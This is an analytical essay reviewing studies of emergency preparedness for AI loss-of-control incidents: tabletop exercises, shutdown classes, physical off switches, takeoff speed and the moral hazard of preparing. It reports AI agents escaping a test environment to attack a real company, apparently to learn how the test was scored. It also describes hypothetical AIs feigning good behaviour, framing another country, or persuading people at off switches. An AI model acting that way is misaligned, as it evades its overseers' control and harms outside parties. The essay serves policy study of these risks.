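The plans follow roughly the same steps companies take after a computer break-in. Someone notices that a system is misbehaving and decides whether this is an emergency. Someone with authority orders a response, engineers contain the system, and people then repair the damage. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, describes gaps in several of these steps.

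Detection depends mostly on tests that developers run on their own models, and few outsiders check the results. A model may behave differently in tests than in use, and nobody can watch every copy of an openly released model. Governments and companies also disagree about what to look for, because they haven't agreed on which abilities would let a system escape control.

The proposals in *AI Emergency Preparedness* rely more on people. Akash Wasil and three colleagues want a US agency to interview researchers at the three to five leading developers, perhaps every month, because those researchers are often the first to notice an unexpected ability. They also want auditors inside the companies and a hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency. They apply these ideas to three scenarios:

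- A developer uses an AI system to automate much of its research, progress accelerates, and the system becomes too capable to control.
- A foreign state steals the weights of such a system, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, and runs it without proper safeguards.
- A company releases a model openly, and users get round its safeguards to obtain help with biological weapons.

In the last two scenarios, nobody can take the weights back once other people have copied them, so almost every useful measure has to come before that. In the first scenario, the government has more to do. Within 48 hours of detecting the warning signs, it should halt development of the system, secure the weights, and bring AI and national security experts together. But the AI in this scenario overtakes the best human scientists within a few days to a few months. Wasil's team therefore thinks it is best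 to intervene before the intelligence explosion begins, so the plan relies largely on prevention.

That moment may not be far away. In the scenario, the generation of AI before the dangerous one makes the developer's research two to three times as fast, and the dangerous one makes it about ten times as fast. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was about twice as fast, close to the speedup from the earlier generation, although it measured something slightly different.

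Somebody also has to decide when a fault becomes an emergency, and Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for this in the safety policies that AI companies publish. Definitions of loss of control vary just as much. A bill in the US Senate covers systems that behave contrary to their instructions, which on a literal reading would include a chatbot that answers in English when someone has asked for French. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, warn that without a workable definition people may cry wolf, and others may then dismiss the whole danger as speculation. They sort events into three degrees, according to how much harm an event does and how hard it is to stop:

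- deviation, which causes some harm or inconvenience but less than the US government counts as a national-level event
- bounded loss of control, which causes great damage and which people can contain, though perhaps at great cost
- strict loss of control, which ends in human extinction

The first boundary is useful because it relies on a threshold that officials already use. The top of the scale works less well. Stix and colleagues leave out human disempowerment because it is so uncertain. As a result, the scale has no clear place for a world in which people survive but permanently lose their say over the future, which opponents of the singularity also fear.

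China has made AI part of its ordinary emergency system. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as dangers to monitor and prevent. Chinese law divides emergency work into four phases, which resemble the usual ones except that prevention and preparedness share a phase and monitoring for early signs of trouble has its own. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines for generative AI that follow the same phases and define four levels of severity. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, point out that China's existing AI rules mainly address harmful content and security breaches, not catastrophes. They want developers to commit in advance to safety measures that take effect when a model crosses a dangerous threshold.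 They compare these commitments to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, so the preparedness they propose is mostly prevention too.

In the United States, a few companies have most of the technical knowledge, but the government has the authority to act. In CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), Janet Egan and two colleagues recommend regular exercises that include both, closer links between the agencies that would respond, and contingency plans that let the government change policy quickly. They also recommend a review after each incident and talks with other countries, even adversaries, about responding in real time. They aim partly to protect the AI industry, because they fear a disaster could set it back for decades, as Chernobyl did nuclear power.

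Containment may be the hardest step. Somani and colleagues think firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough, and that containment could fail if a system gains control of substantial resources before anyone notices. Stix and colleagues focus on limits people can set in advance on where a system works, what it can access and what it may do without asking. An AI that books hospital appointments needs access to the diary but not the ability to send money. Because such limits are in place before an emergency, they don't depend on a quick response. But companies have to loosen them to get more valuable work out of AI, and Stix and colleagues expect commercial and strategic pressure to do so.

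### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has rehearsed the part of an emergency in which officials decide what to do. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND held over two months from spring 2025. The format allows for 10 to 16 players, who act as the National Security Council committee that advises the US president. Fifty people took part, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

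The exercise opens after a huge cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. The second half is set a week later, when the government learns that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and started taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their aims.

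The players' response depended on who they thought the attacker was. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks and stop the AI spreading. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. A wrong guess could start a conflict between the two countries whose cooperation mattered most, and an AI that understood this would have a reason to make its attack look Chinese.

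The players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

The players lacked much of what they needed for anything more ambitious. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, whether they could shut down some without shutting down all of them, or how a shutdown would affect the people who relied on them. The government had no quick way to analyse an unfamiliar AI model, and would have needed information from AI companies and the owners of the affected networks. Players also wanted backups for finance, food and health care, a private channel to Beijing, and communications the AI could not have compromised. Two groups asked for a plan for talking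 to the public, but neither could agree on whether to encourage people to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if a rogue AI had spread this far.

All four groups, including one made up entirely of current and former officials, wanted to shut down selected systems but doubted that the government could do it. Their doubt is decent evidence that the government lacked this ability in 2025.

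The exercise can't show whether filling the gap would save anyone. RAND wrote both halves of the story in advance, so the AI agents spread regardless of what the players decided in the first half. It also can't show how likely such an attack is, or how officials would behave after a week with little sleep. Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which players might have rapid attribution or better-protected infrastructure. Comparing those runs with the first four could show which capabilities change people's decisions, but not which ones would stop a superintelligence.

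### Three last resorts

In every run the players wanted to counterattack the rogue AI, but they were unsure how. Another RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), examined three options that the United States might conceivably carry out alone and at short notice. Vermeer assumed that the AI had spread around the world, or was about to, and threatened humanity with imminent catastrophe.

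One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the resulting electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions

Buildings would shield much of the equipment inside them from the electromagnetic pulses of nuclear explosions, and nobody can find out how much without trying the plan. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and strike back. People would also need electricity and computers to fight the AI, so the pulses could do more harm to people than to the AI.

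Another option is to shut down the internet, which could slow the AI's spread and make it harder for its copies to coordinate. But the shutdown would probably be incomplete, because the internet has so many alternative routes in so many countries. A shutdown would also cut people off from essential services.

The last option is to release specialised AI to hunt the rogue system down, or to compete with it for the computing resources it needs. Vermeer considers this speculative, and the new AI might also escape control.

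Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable, that countries should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that the lack of good countermeasures makes prevention most important. His conclusions are striking support for opponents of the singularity because they come from an institution that has spent decades planning for nuclear war. But he deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which might work before an AI has spread. His paper is therefore good evidence against waiting until the AI is everywhere, but it doesn't show whether an earlier response would succeed.

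### Extremely costly or impossible

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, is more hopeful, even though he had reviewed Vermeer's paper and knew how weak the last resorts were. He separates cases where regaining control would be "extremely costly" from cases where it would be "impossible". Emergency plans are for the costly cases. No plan can help once an impossible case has happened, so people have to make changes in advance that turn as many impossible cases as they can into costly ones.

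He thus accepts part of the futility argument. In an impossible case, *r*, the share of the harm a response would remove, is zero. He disagrees with opponents about how many cases are impossible and whether people can reduce that number.

He divides the costly cases into accidents and attacks by an adversary. In an accident, AI systems might react to one another faster than people can follow, as trading programs do in a sudden market crash. The trouble stops when something breaks the connection, so automatic circuit breakers suit it well. Stock exchanges, power grids and nuclear reactors already have them. An adversary adapts to whatever people do. Against one, Gruetzemacher wants officials to escalate step by step and to keep each measure in place until they are sure the threat has gone. He groups the measures into three classes:

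- Class 0 measures disrupt at most a single data centre.
- Class 1 measures restrict networks, groups of data centres or robots.
- Class 2 measures shut down power and production over wide areas, probably affecting food, water and medical care for billions of people.

Containment only stops the system from acting freely. If people restore the networks or the power before removing the system, it may be able to act freely again, and it could have left hidden copies of itself. Gruetzemacher's only sure remedy is to keep part of the shutdown in place indefinitely or replace the equipment. Recovery then has to repair the damage done by both the AI and the shutdown. He would judge it partly by the kind of government that emerges, since a recovery that restored electricity but concentrated political power in a few hands would be inadequate.

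He suggests using each class of measure only when the damage from the AI has reached roughly the damage that the measure itself would do. The inequality *p* × *r* × *H* > *C* can describe this decision too, if *p* is the chance that the alarm is real, *r* is the chance that the shutdown would work, *H* is the harm if nobody acts, and *C* is the harm done by the shutdown. Suppose that the AI would kill all 8 billion people and a worldwide shutdown would kill 100 million. If the shutdown has a 50% chance of working, it saves lives on average when *p* is more than

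100 million ÷ (0.5 × 8 billion) = 2.5%

If a shutdown has only a 5% chance of working, it is justified only when *p*, the probability that the alarm is real, is more than 25%. If it has a 1% chance of working, it isn't justified even when the alarm is certainly real.

If stored food and local power supplies cut the deaths from a shutdown to 10 million, the thresholds would fall to 0.25%, 2.5% and 12.5%. Gruetzemacher argues for this kind of resilience because leaders are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they know their own people can survive it.

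The example also exposes a weakness in Gruetzemacher's plan. He wants extremely high confidence that the threat is real before anyone orders a Class 2 shutdown, but admits that people may not be able to reach that confidence quickly, so a leader who waits for it may act too late. But a leader who acts on a 2.5% chance will be wrong 39 times out of 40, killing 100 million people each time, and no government could survive even one such mistake. Better detection and verification would ease the problem, but he leaves both outside his framework.

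### What physical limits can do

Gruetzemacher's more ambitious claim is that people can make the impossible cases rarer without outwitting a superintelligence. On this view, engineers should build defences that rest on the laws of physics and mathematics, because a superintelligence could not break them. Vermeer and Heitzenrater likewise argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that a superintelligence would be bound by the limits of computation, information theory and physics. They are answering the fatalism they see in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

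Gruetzemacher gives two examples. Robots could be designed to stop working unless equipment under human control regularly authorises them, and this check could be built into the hardware so that software can't override it. Power stations could keep a physical off switch that can't be bypassed by hacking, and restarting them could require two people to prove in person who they are.

Defences such as a switch with no network connection partly answer the argument that a superintelligence would try every possible way around a plan. It couldn't reach the switch over a network, so it would have to use less certain methods, such as persuading the person at the switch, and each attempt would risk discovery.

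But people have to design, build and operate these defences, and can make mistakes at every stage. Gruetzemacher's examples also assume that systems now considered secure would withstand a superintelligence, which is much of what opponents deny. His method begins by identifying every situation from which people could not regain control. Nobody could be sure the list was complete, and he doesn't know which organisation could manage the work. Many of the defences would also have to be worldwide, since an AI that couldn't use American robots might use another country's.

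According to *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defences that could stop a hostile superintelligence would also stop one that obeyed a criminal, a rogue state or a company trying to seize power. Alignment can't provide this protection, because a perfectly obedient system is still dangerous if someone malicious controls it. Such defences would therefore be very valuable, which is a good reason to fund the research but doesn't make it more likely to succeed.

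Physical limits mean that a superintelligence could not do everything, but opponents can accept this. They need only claim that it would find one way around the plan before people stopped it, which depends partly on how fast people respond.

### How quickly people responded in 2026

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, provides some evidence about speed. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own AI agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. It announced this the next day. The agents had been taking a test of their hacking abilities in a supposedly isolated environment. An independent investigation by METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the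 test was scored.

Attribution came nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended. RAND's players waited a week in the story to learn who had attacked them, which was, if anything, slightly optimistic. Attribution was also easier for OpenAI than it would have been for a government, because the agents were OpenAI's own.

The delay appears to have been much longer in another 2026 incident, which involved access to a Medicare portal in Australia. According to the reported dates, the access took place on 18 June and the Australian government received a report of it on 10 September, 84 days later.

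Zhang and colleagues compare recent rules that set much shorter deadlines. California gives large developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. The European Union's voluntary code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five for serious cybersecurity breaches. These rules might not have covered either incident, and they require reports to American and European authorities rather than Australian ones. Reporting deadlines also help little until someone notices the incident.

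The July attack was probably a Class 0 incident in Gruetzemacher's terms, because OpenAI could stop its agents without shutting down anything the public depended on. Two months earlier he had given a similar example, in which an agent attacks outside systems from a data centre until its developer detects and terminates it.

Nine days was soon enough for these agents, but it might be far too slow for a system that copied itself. If the number of copies doubled every day, one copy would become 8 in three days and 512 in nine. The system would run out of computers long before day 84, when there would be about 2 × 10^25 copies. Responding quickly can mean switching off a few machines instead of a country's networks.

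### Takeoff speed and warning shots

The time responders would have depends on takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If this takes years, the first systems to escape control will probably be too weak to overcome human efforts to stop them. Each escape could then serve as a warning shot, a serious but survivable incident that reveals a danger before a catastrophe. Governments could learn which alarms and shutdown switches failed and who lacked the authority to act, and fix these problems before a more capable system escaped. Most losses of control would then be damaging but reversible, and preparation could prevent a meaningful share of the harm.

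If takeoff lasts only days, as in the fastest version of the scenario from Wasil's team, the first system to escape might be impossible to stop before experts could work out a response. There would have been no earlier warning from a comparable system. The premise that emergency planning is futile would then be nearly true, and the only useful preparations would be those already in place, such as physical off switches.

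Even a slow takeoff might not bring clear warnings, because a system that could plan far ahead might behave well until it was strong enough to win. Gruetzemacher gives one reason to expect some warnings anyway. If resilience has closed off the easiest routes to power, a system that expects its developers to replace it soon may take a big risk rather than wait. Its attempt would probably fail, and people would learn from it. This is plausible, but it requires the system to act against people while it is still weak enough to lose.

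People also have to draw the right lesson from a warning. A CNAS commentary called the July incident a warning shot that Washington must not ignore. The incident showed that AI agents can escape a test environment and attack a real company, which had been easy to dismiss as speculation. OpenAI later paused some of its training. But the mild swine flu pandemic gave the British government a false sense of security, and the July attack could do the same if people remember mainly that OpenAI contained the agents.

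Since nobody knows how fast takeoff will be, the value of an emergency plan is an average over the possibilities. Suppose that a slow takeoff has a 60% chance and a fast one 40%, and that preparation would remove 20% of the expected deaths after a slow takeoff and none after a fast one. It might seem that *r* is 0.6 × 20%, or 12%. But catastrophe is probably more likely after a fast takeoff. If everyone dies in 5% of slow takeoffs and 20% of fast ones, the total risk is

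0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20% = 3% + 8% = 11%

Preparation helps only with the 3 of the 11 points of risk that come from slow takeoffs, so *r* is 3/11 × 20%, or about 5.5%. An emergency plan is worth less than half as much as in the simpler calculation because it helps least in the cases that create most of the danger.

Preparation would still be worth its cost with these invented numbers. It reduces the total risk by 0.6 percentage points, and a $1 trillion American programme would break even at about 0.03 points. The benefit would fall below that only if a slow takeoff had less than a 3% chance of happening, or if preparation removed less than 1% of the harm after a slow takeoff. Some opponents think that a superintelligence would win however slowly it arrived. They can accept everything here about takeoff speed and still call preparation futile, and nobody can prove them wrong, because the assumption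 that preparation removes 20% of the harm isn't based on any measurement.

There is better evidence that an emergency plan could work if people act early. When a developer's research first starts to accelerate, or when a few agents escape from a test, people can still stop one company's training run or cut the power to one building. Once a capable system has spread around the world, Vermeer's three options may be the only ones left. An emergency plan therefore has the best chance if it takes effect before anyone is sure there is an emergency. That requires agreed triggers, regular drills, and an official with the legal power to halt a company's work even when the evidence may turn out to be wrong.

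## Whether preparing makes the catastrophe more likely

The case for preparing depends on the assumption that preparation doesn't make a catastrophe more likely. Critics think it could. Companies and governments might take bigger risks because they feel protected, which economists call moral hazard. Money and attention might move from preventing the catastrophe to responding to it. And if a government openly plans for a catastrophe, people might come to see it as acceptable or inevitable and stop trying to prevent it.

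Suppose that preparation cuts the harm by a share *r* but raises the probability by a share *m*, for any of these reasons. The expected loss changes from *p* × *H* to

*p* × (1 + *m*) × *H* × (1 − *r*)

Even if it costs nothing, preparation then helps only when (1 + *m*) × (1 − *r*) is less than 1, which means that

*m* < *r* ÷ (1 − *r*)

| Share of the harm removed (*r*) | Break-even rise in probability (*m*) | Break-even risk, starting from 10% |
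|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 20% |
| 20% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 1% | about 1% | 10.1% |

Preparation that halves the harm from a catastrophe is worth having unless it doubles the chance of one. But if it removes only 1% of the harm, it does more damage than good once it raises that chance from 10% to just over 10.1%, an increase nobody could detect. A small chance of helping is therefore better than none only if the planning encourages almost no extra risk, a condition that people who defend emergency planning against a superintelligence often leave out. A plan that doesn't work can still encourage risk if people believe in it, so one of Clarke's fantasy documents could be worse than no plan.

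The problem is more serious if preparation helps only in the milder disasters. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an AI disaster that kills a million people and a 5% chance of one that kills all 8 billion. A plan that halves the deaths in the milder disaster saves 100,000 lives on average. The extinction risk amounts to 400 million expected deaths, so the plan does net harm if it raises the chance of extinction from 5% to more than about 5.001%. Nobody can measure so small an effect, so it is more important to judge whether a particular plan is likely to raise or lower that chance.

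### Shelters and crisis relocation

Americans argued about this during the Cold War, when their government had to decide how far to protect civilians from nuclear attack. Herman Kahn, a RAND strategist, made the best-known case for shelters. In *How Many Can Be Saved* (1959), he argued that nuclear war would be an unprecedented but limited catastrophe, so preparation could affect how many people survived. He rejected the common belief that it would mean mutual annihilation whatever anyone did. A sympathetic commentary from the Hoover Institution credits him with showing that civil defence reduces casualties "by orders of magnitude". Even a tenfold reduction would make *r* 90% and the break-even *m* 900%, so anyone who believed that claim could accept a lot of moral hazard.

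Some people thought it wrong even to discuss surviving a nuclear war. Kahn's *In Defense of Thinking* (1962) answered them with the example of forced prostitution in Victorian England, which lasted as long as it did partly because people could not talk about it openly. The example shows that silence can help an evil persist. But the Victorians needed to talk about ending the trade, while Kahn also wanted to talk about surviving a war, which is what worried his critics.

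President Kennedy made a more modest case in May 1961, telling Congress that civil defence could not deter an attack but was insurance against an irrational attack or a miscalculation. Blanchard (1985), in *American Civil Defense 1945–1984*, describes what followed from a federal civil defence planner's point of view. By Kennedy's death in 1963, officials had found 110 million fallout shelter places in existing buildings and stocked 14 million of them with supplies. Support then faded. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, on the theory that neither would attack while both were exposed to retaliation. On this theory, very good shelters would be dangerous because they would weaken the threat that kept the other side from attacking.

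In 1975 the Defense Department began planning to evacuate cities before an attack, which it called crisis relocation. In 1982 the Reagan administration made this the centre of a seven-year programme estimated to cost $4.2 billion. About 145 million people lived in the 400 or so areas that FEMA, the federal disaster agency, considered most at risk. FEMA expected to have three to seven days to move them to safer areas. It believed evacuation could raise the share of Americans who initially survived an attack from about 40% to as much as 80%.

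If FEMA was right, the plans would have cut deaths from 60% of the population to 20%. That makes *r* two thirds, so the plans would have been worth having unless they tripled the probability of war. But *The Federal Emergency Management Agency's Plan For Revitalizing U.S. Civil Defense* (1984), a review by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that planners had finished only 1,489 of the 3,135 initial plans, generally for less populated places, and none of the enhanced plans for keeping essential services and industries going afterwards. GAO did not test FEMA's survival estimates. If the actual programme would have raised survival only from 40% to 43%, *r* would have been 5%, and a rise of little more than 5% in the probability of war would have cancelled the benefit.

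Blanchard summarises opponents as claiming that civil defence would be useless and that it was likely to stimulate nuclear war. Both claims can be true, because a plan that wouldn't work can still make leaders bolder if they believe in it. The less a plan would achieve, the less extra risk of war it can justify.

Evacuation could also have increased the danger without making anyone feel safe. FEMA thought a surprise attack unlikely because the Soviets would first have to empty their own cities, which would warn the Americans. By the same reasoning, an American evacuation would have alarmed Moscow. In 1966, Kahn and other supporters of shelters had warned President Johnson that last-minute preparations might be "too provocative or too alarming" to order in a crisis. They wanted the country to prepare in quiet times instead. Their advice applies to AI as well. A government that suddenly disconnects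 its networks during a crisis could look as if it were preparing for war, but it probably wouldn't if it had agreed on the procedure with its rivals beforehand.

Some doctors objected to the planning itself. In the early 1980s the Defense Department asked civilian hospitals to promise 50,000 beds for casualties from what it described as a future conventional war overseas. Physicians for Social Responsibility, a national group that opposed the spread of nuclear arms, thought the real purpose was to prepare for a limited nuclear war. Its supporters feared that hospitals that signed up would make such a war look survivable. An official replied that the department had not designed the plan for nuclear casualties, but that it would be "absurd to deny the possibility" that someone might use nuclear weapons, according to Synapse's *This Date in UCSF History* (1982).

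The University of California's hospitals and San Francisco General did not adopt the plan, but 433 other hospitals promised nearly 36,000 beds. AUSA, an association that supports the US Army, warned in *Doctors Obstructing Plans for Combat Medical Care* that thousands of wounded soldiers might die untreated without a workable plan. Refusing could therefore have done serious harm if the war had been conventional, as the department expected. The military never used the system, but it later became the model for the US National Disaster Medical System.

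A 1979 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, set out the main disagreement. Some observers thought civil defence helped deter war by making American retaliation more credible. Others thought a vigorous programme would lead people to see nuclear war as "survivable" rather than "unthinkable", and so make it more likely.

The record doesn't show who was right. The United States never built a programme strong enough to test either theory. The Soviet Union spent ten to fifteen times as much, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Is Ronald Reagan Abandoning Civil Defense?* (1985), which favoured civil defence, and no nuclear war followed. Comparing years of high and low spending wouldn't help, because crises caused the spending. Congress gave Kennedy all the money he requested during the Berlin crisis of 1961, then cut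 his request heavily the next year, when the crisis had passed.

A plan can fail politically before anyone tests it. Houston refused to take part in relocation planning (Texas Observer, 1980), and Congress gave FEMA $148 million of the $252 million it wanted for 1983. By 1985 the proposed budget had apparently ended crisis relocation. Blanchard saw more promise in FEMA's newer approach, which prepared communities for hurricanes and chemical accidents as well as nuclear attack. It is also harder to accuse planners of making nuclear war acceptable when the same shelters protect people from tornadoes.

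### Levees, seat belts and cooling the planet

Researchers have better evidence on moral hazard in other fields. The geographer Gilbert White argued in the 1940s that levees can increase flood losses, because people build on land they now think is safe. Suppose a levee cuts the yearly chance of a flood from 5% to 0.5% in a district with £10 million of property. The expected loss falls from £500,000 a year to £50,000. If the district then grows to £100 million of property, the expected loss returns to £500,000 a year. After a hurricane in 1965, developers built many thousands of houses behind the levees protecting low-lying parts of New Orleans, and Hurricane Katrina flooded much of that land in 2005. People did get decades of use from the houses, which offset some of the loss.

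The evidence on seat belts is more reassuring. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared seat belt use across the American states and found that belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belts made drivers careless. The economist Sam Peltzman had argued in 1975 that American car safety rules had not reduced road deaths overall, because drivers who felt safer drove more dangerously and killed more pedestrians.

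Preparing for a disaster may encourage more risk-taking when others would bear the harm. Drivers still get hurt when they crash, whereas a developer who builds on a flood plain can sell the houses and leave the buyers and the government with the losses. AI companies would be like the developer in a survivable disaster, because they would keep the profits from a risky system while the public bore most of the harm. Extinction would kill their staff too, which makes their position in that case closer to the driver's. Moral hazard is therefore most likely in survivable disasters, where emergency plans are also most likely to work.

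The experiments closest to the question about AI concern geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Critics fear that people who hear of such a fallback will care less about cutting emissions. In a German study published in 2016, Christine Merk and colleagues told some participants about the spraying and then let everyone spend money on carbon offsets. The people who had been told about it bought more offsets, perhaps because such a drastic proposal convinced them that the problem was serious.

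How a fallback is described also matters. Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues reported in 2019 that Americans who read about geoengineering as a major solution worried less about climate change, which made them less supportive of cutting emissions. Describing it as potentially disastrous had the opposite effect. Being honest that an emergency plan for AI would probably fail against a superintelligence might therefore strengthen support for prevention. But these experiments measured how members of the public responded just after reading. The people whose carelessness matters most for AI run companies and governments, and nobody has measured *m* for them.

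### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, three philosophers, think that work to make AI safer could itself be the danger. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2025), Cappelen and colleagues imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. At four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Anyone who gives it to her does her harm, because she will still fall, but from higher up. They argue that safety measures do the same for AI:

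1. AI will eventually have a safety failure, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. If people provide safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

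If all four premises are true, people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues find this conclusion highly implausible and challenge readers to find the false premise. They don't object to sterilising surgical instruments or using checklists in aircraft maintenance, because these practices don't obviously make the instruments or aircraft more dangerous over time.

Optimists reject the claim that AI is certain to fail, because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, and that it needs a precision that destruction doesn't. A bullseye that covers a tenth of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard to hit as the board. AI might strengthen defence as much as attack, but chance would still put attack ahead at times, and the later that happened, the worse it would be. These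 are good reasons to expect a failure eventually if development continues, but people could also stop it. One commenter on LessWrong's post about *AI Safety* objects that the paper seems to miss pausing or halting development, the main safety measure that people like Yudkowsky want. Cappelen and colleagues mention not building such systems only briefly, as a reply for others to explore.

Another reply accepts that AI will fail but denies that a later failure has to be worse, because people can limit the damage. This is the equivalent of putting a net under the climber, and it is the reply closest to emergency planning. Cappelen and colleagues answer that undoing harm is even harder than preventing it, and that nobody can bring back the dead. They add that efforts to limit damage may change when failures happen. Even if the average date stays the same, spreading out the possible dates can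 raise the expected harm. Suppose the damage from a failure grows with the square of the time until it happens. A failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage. If the failure is equally likely to come in year 5 or year 15, the average damage is

(25 + 225) ÷ 2 = 125

The arithmetic is right, but they don't explain why a net would spread out the dates of the falls. They also accept that ordinary ways of limiting harm, such as antiviral drugs, can be valuable unless those measures encourage faster development of powerful AI.

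Cappelen and colleagues use "holism" for the reply that people should look beyond the first failure, and they consider three versions of it. The first is that people might learn more from a serious failure than from a mild one. The second is that the benefits of AI might outweigh even a final catastrophe. The third is that the final catastrophe might be coming anyway, in which case people should prevent the smaller ones before it. To illustrate the third, they imagine a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. If nobody can save the town or the city, it would be absurd to let the village die so that the first attack is a small one. They agree, but reply that nobody can be certain an AI catastrophe is coming, and that destroying the village might lead people to protect the town. They think the benefits of AI are too speculative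 to rely on, and they answer the argument about learning by saying that if chalk is harmful on one climb, it is harmful on every climb.

That answer overlooks a difference between a climber's fall and an AI failure. A climber who falls to the ground has to start again, but after an AI failure developers still have their chips, their methods and usually the model, so they can resume from about where they were. An early failure makes a later one less dangerous only if it leads people to stop or change course. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people would apply the lessons of failure fast enough, which weakens their own reason for preferring an early failure. Their argument is most convincing against safety measures that hide problems until a system is very powerful, and much less convincing against measures that reveal problems sooner.

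### Alignment as a selling point

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, makes a more practical objection to work on alignment. He thinks the main danger is the power that a superintelligence would give to whoever controls it, whether a person or the machine itself. A superintelligence might discover what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easy way to kill most of humanity. Aligning one company's system would not protect people from this, because others could build systems without the same restrictions. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt's finding that it took only a few hundred dollars to retrain an open model to be far more helpful in making pandemic agents.

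Alignment work also makes AI easier to sell. Nielsen's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method Christiano helped invent. Earlier chatbots were often offensive, but this method made ChatGPT polite enough to become one of the most rapidly adopted consumer products in history, which helped start a race to build superintelligence. Nielsen therefore believes that many people who work on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

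He doesn't want companies to stop aligning their systems. He compares alignment to arm strength in a swimmer, who needs it but will swim worse after training nothing else. Whether alignment work does more harm than good depends on how much it lowers the risk of losing control of AI and how much it raises the risk of misuse, and he estimates neither. Suppose it cuts the chance of a catastrophe from loss of control from 10% to 5% and raises the chance of one from misuse from 4% to 8%. The total falls from 14% to 13%, so the work is still worthwhile. If the chance from misuse rises to 10% instead, the total is 15% and the work does harm. ChatGPT is good evidence that alignment can speed up AI, but it doesn't show by how much, since companies had strong reasons to make chatbots less offensive and might soon have found another way to do it.

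Both objections apply much more to AI safety work than to emergency planning. Training a model to behave well makes it more useful to customers, but installing a backup generator in a hospital does not. Nielsen proposes that people ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society, especially for governance and defence. Most emergency planning builds capacity elsewhere.

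Emergency planning might make a catastrophe more likely by encouraging people to take greater risks with AI. Egan and her colleagues at CNAS want emergency plans partly to protect the AI industry from the backlash after a disaster, and Jackson expects resilience to help countries profit from AI for longer. If companies can cite public emergency plans when they ask for permission to release riskier systems, the plans make those releases easier. But preparation can also make a catastrophe less likely. Gruetzemacher thinks leaders would shut down a dangerous system sooner if their people could survive the shutdown.

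### Measures that serve both strategies

Cappelen and colleagues describe a measure that their own argument doesn't apply to. Handles fixed to a rock face make a climber less likely to fall, and if she does fall, she can grab one to slow herself down. She may climb higher than before and still be safer. Several measures against AI disasters work this way, so people who want to prepare and people who want to stop superintelligence could both support them.

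Incident reporting is one of them. If a company has to report an escaped agent quickly, other companies have time to check their own systems, which limits the harm. The reports also show regulators which practices to forbid before a worse failure. This reverses the effect of chalk, because small failures become visible while AI is still weak enough for people to recover. Reporting works only if companies disclose incidents that did little damage, and they have good reason to keep those quiet. Aviation regulators have dealt with a similar problem by waiving some penalties for pilots who report their own mistakes.

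Monitoring computing power also helps both opposition and preparation. Opponents need it because nobody could enforce a limit on training without knowing where large clusters of AI chips are and what their owners use them for. Emergency officials need the same information to find the building where a dangerous system is running. The two groups would still disagree about how much to monitor. Officials who only want to respond to emergencies could manage with an up-to-date register of large data centres, while MIRI's treaty would need inspectors at much smaller ones.

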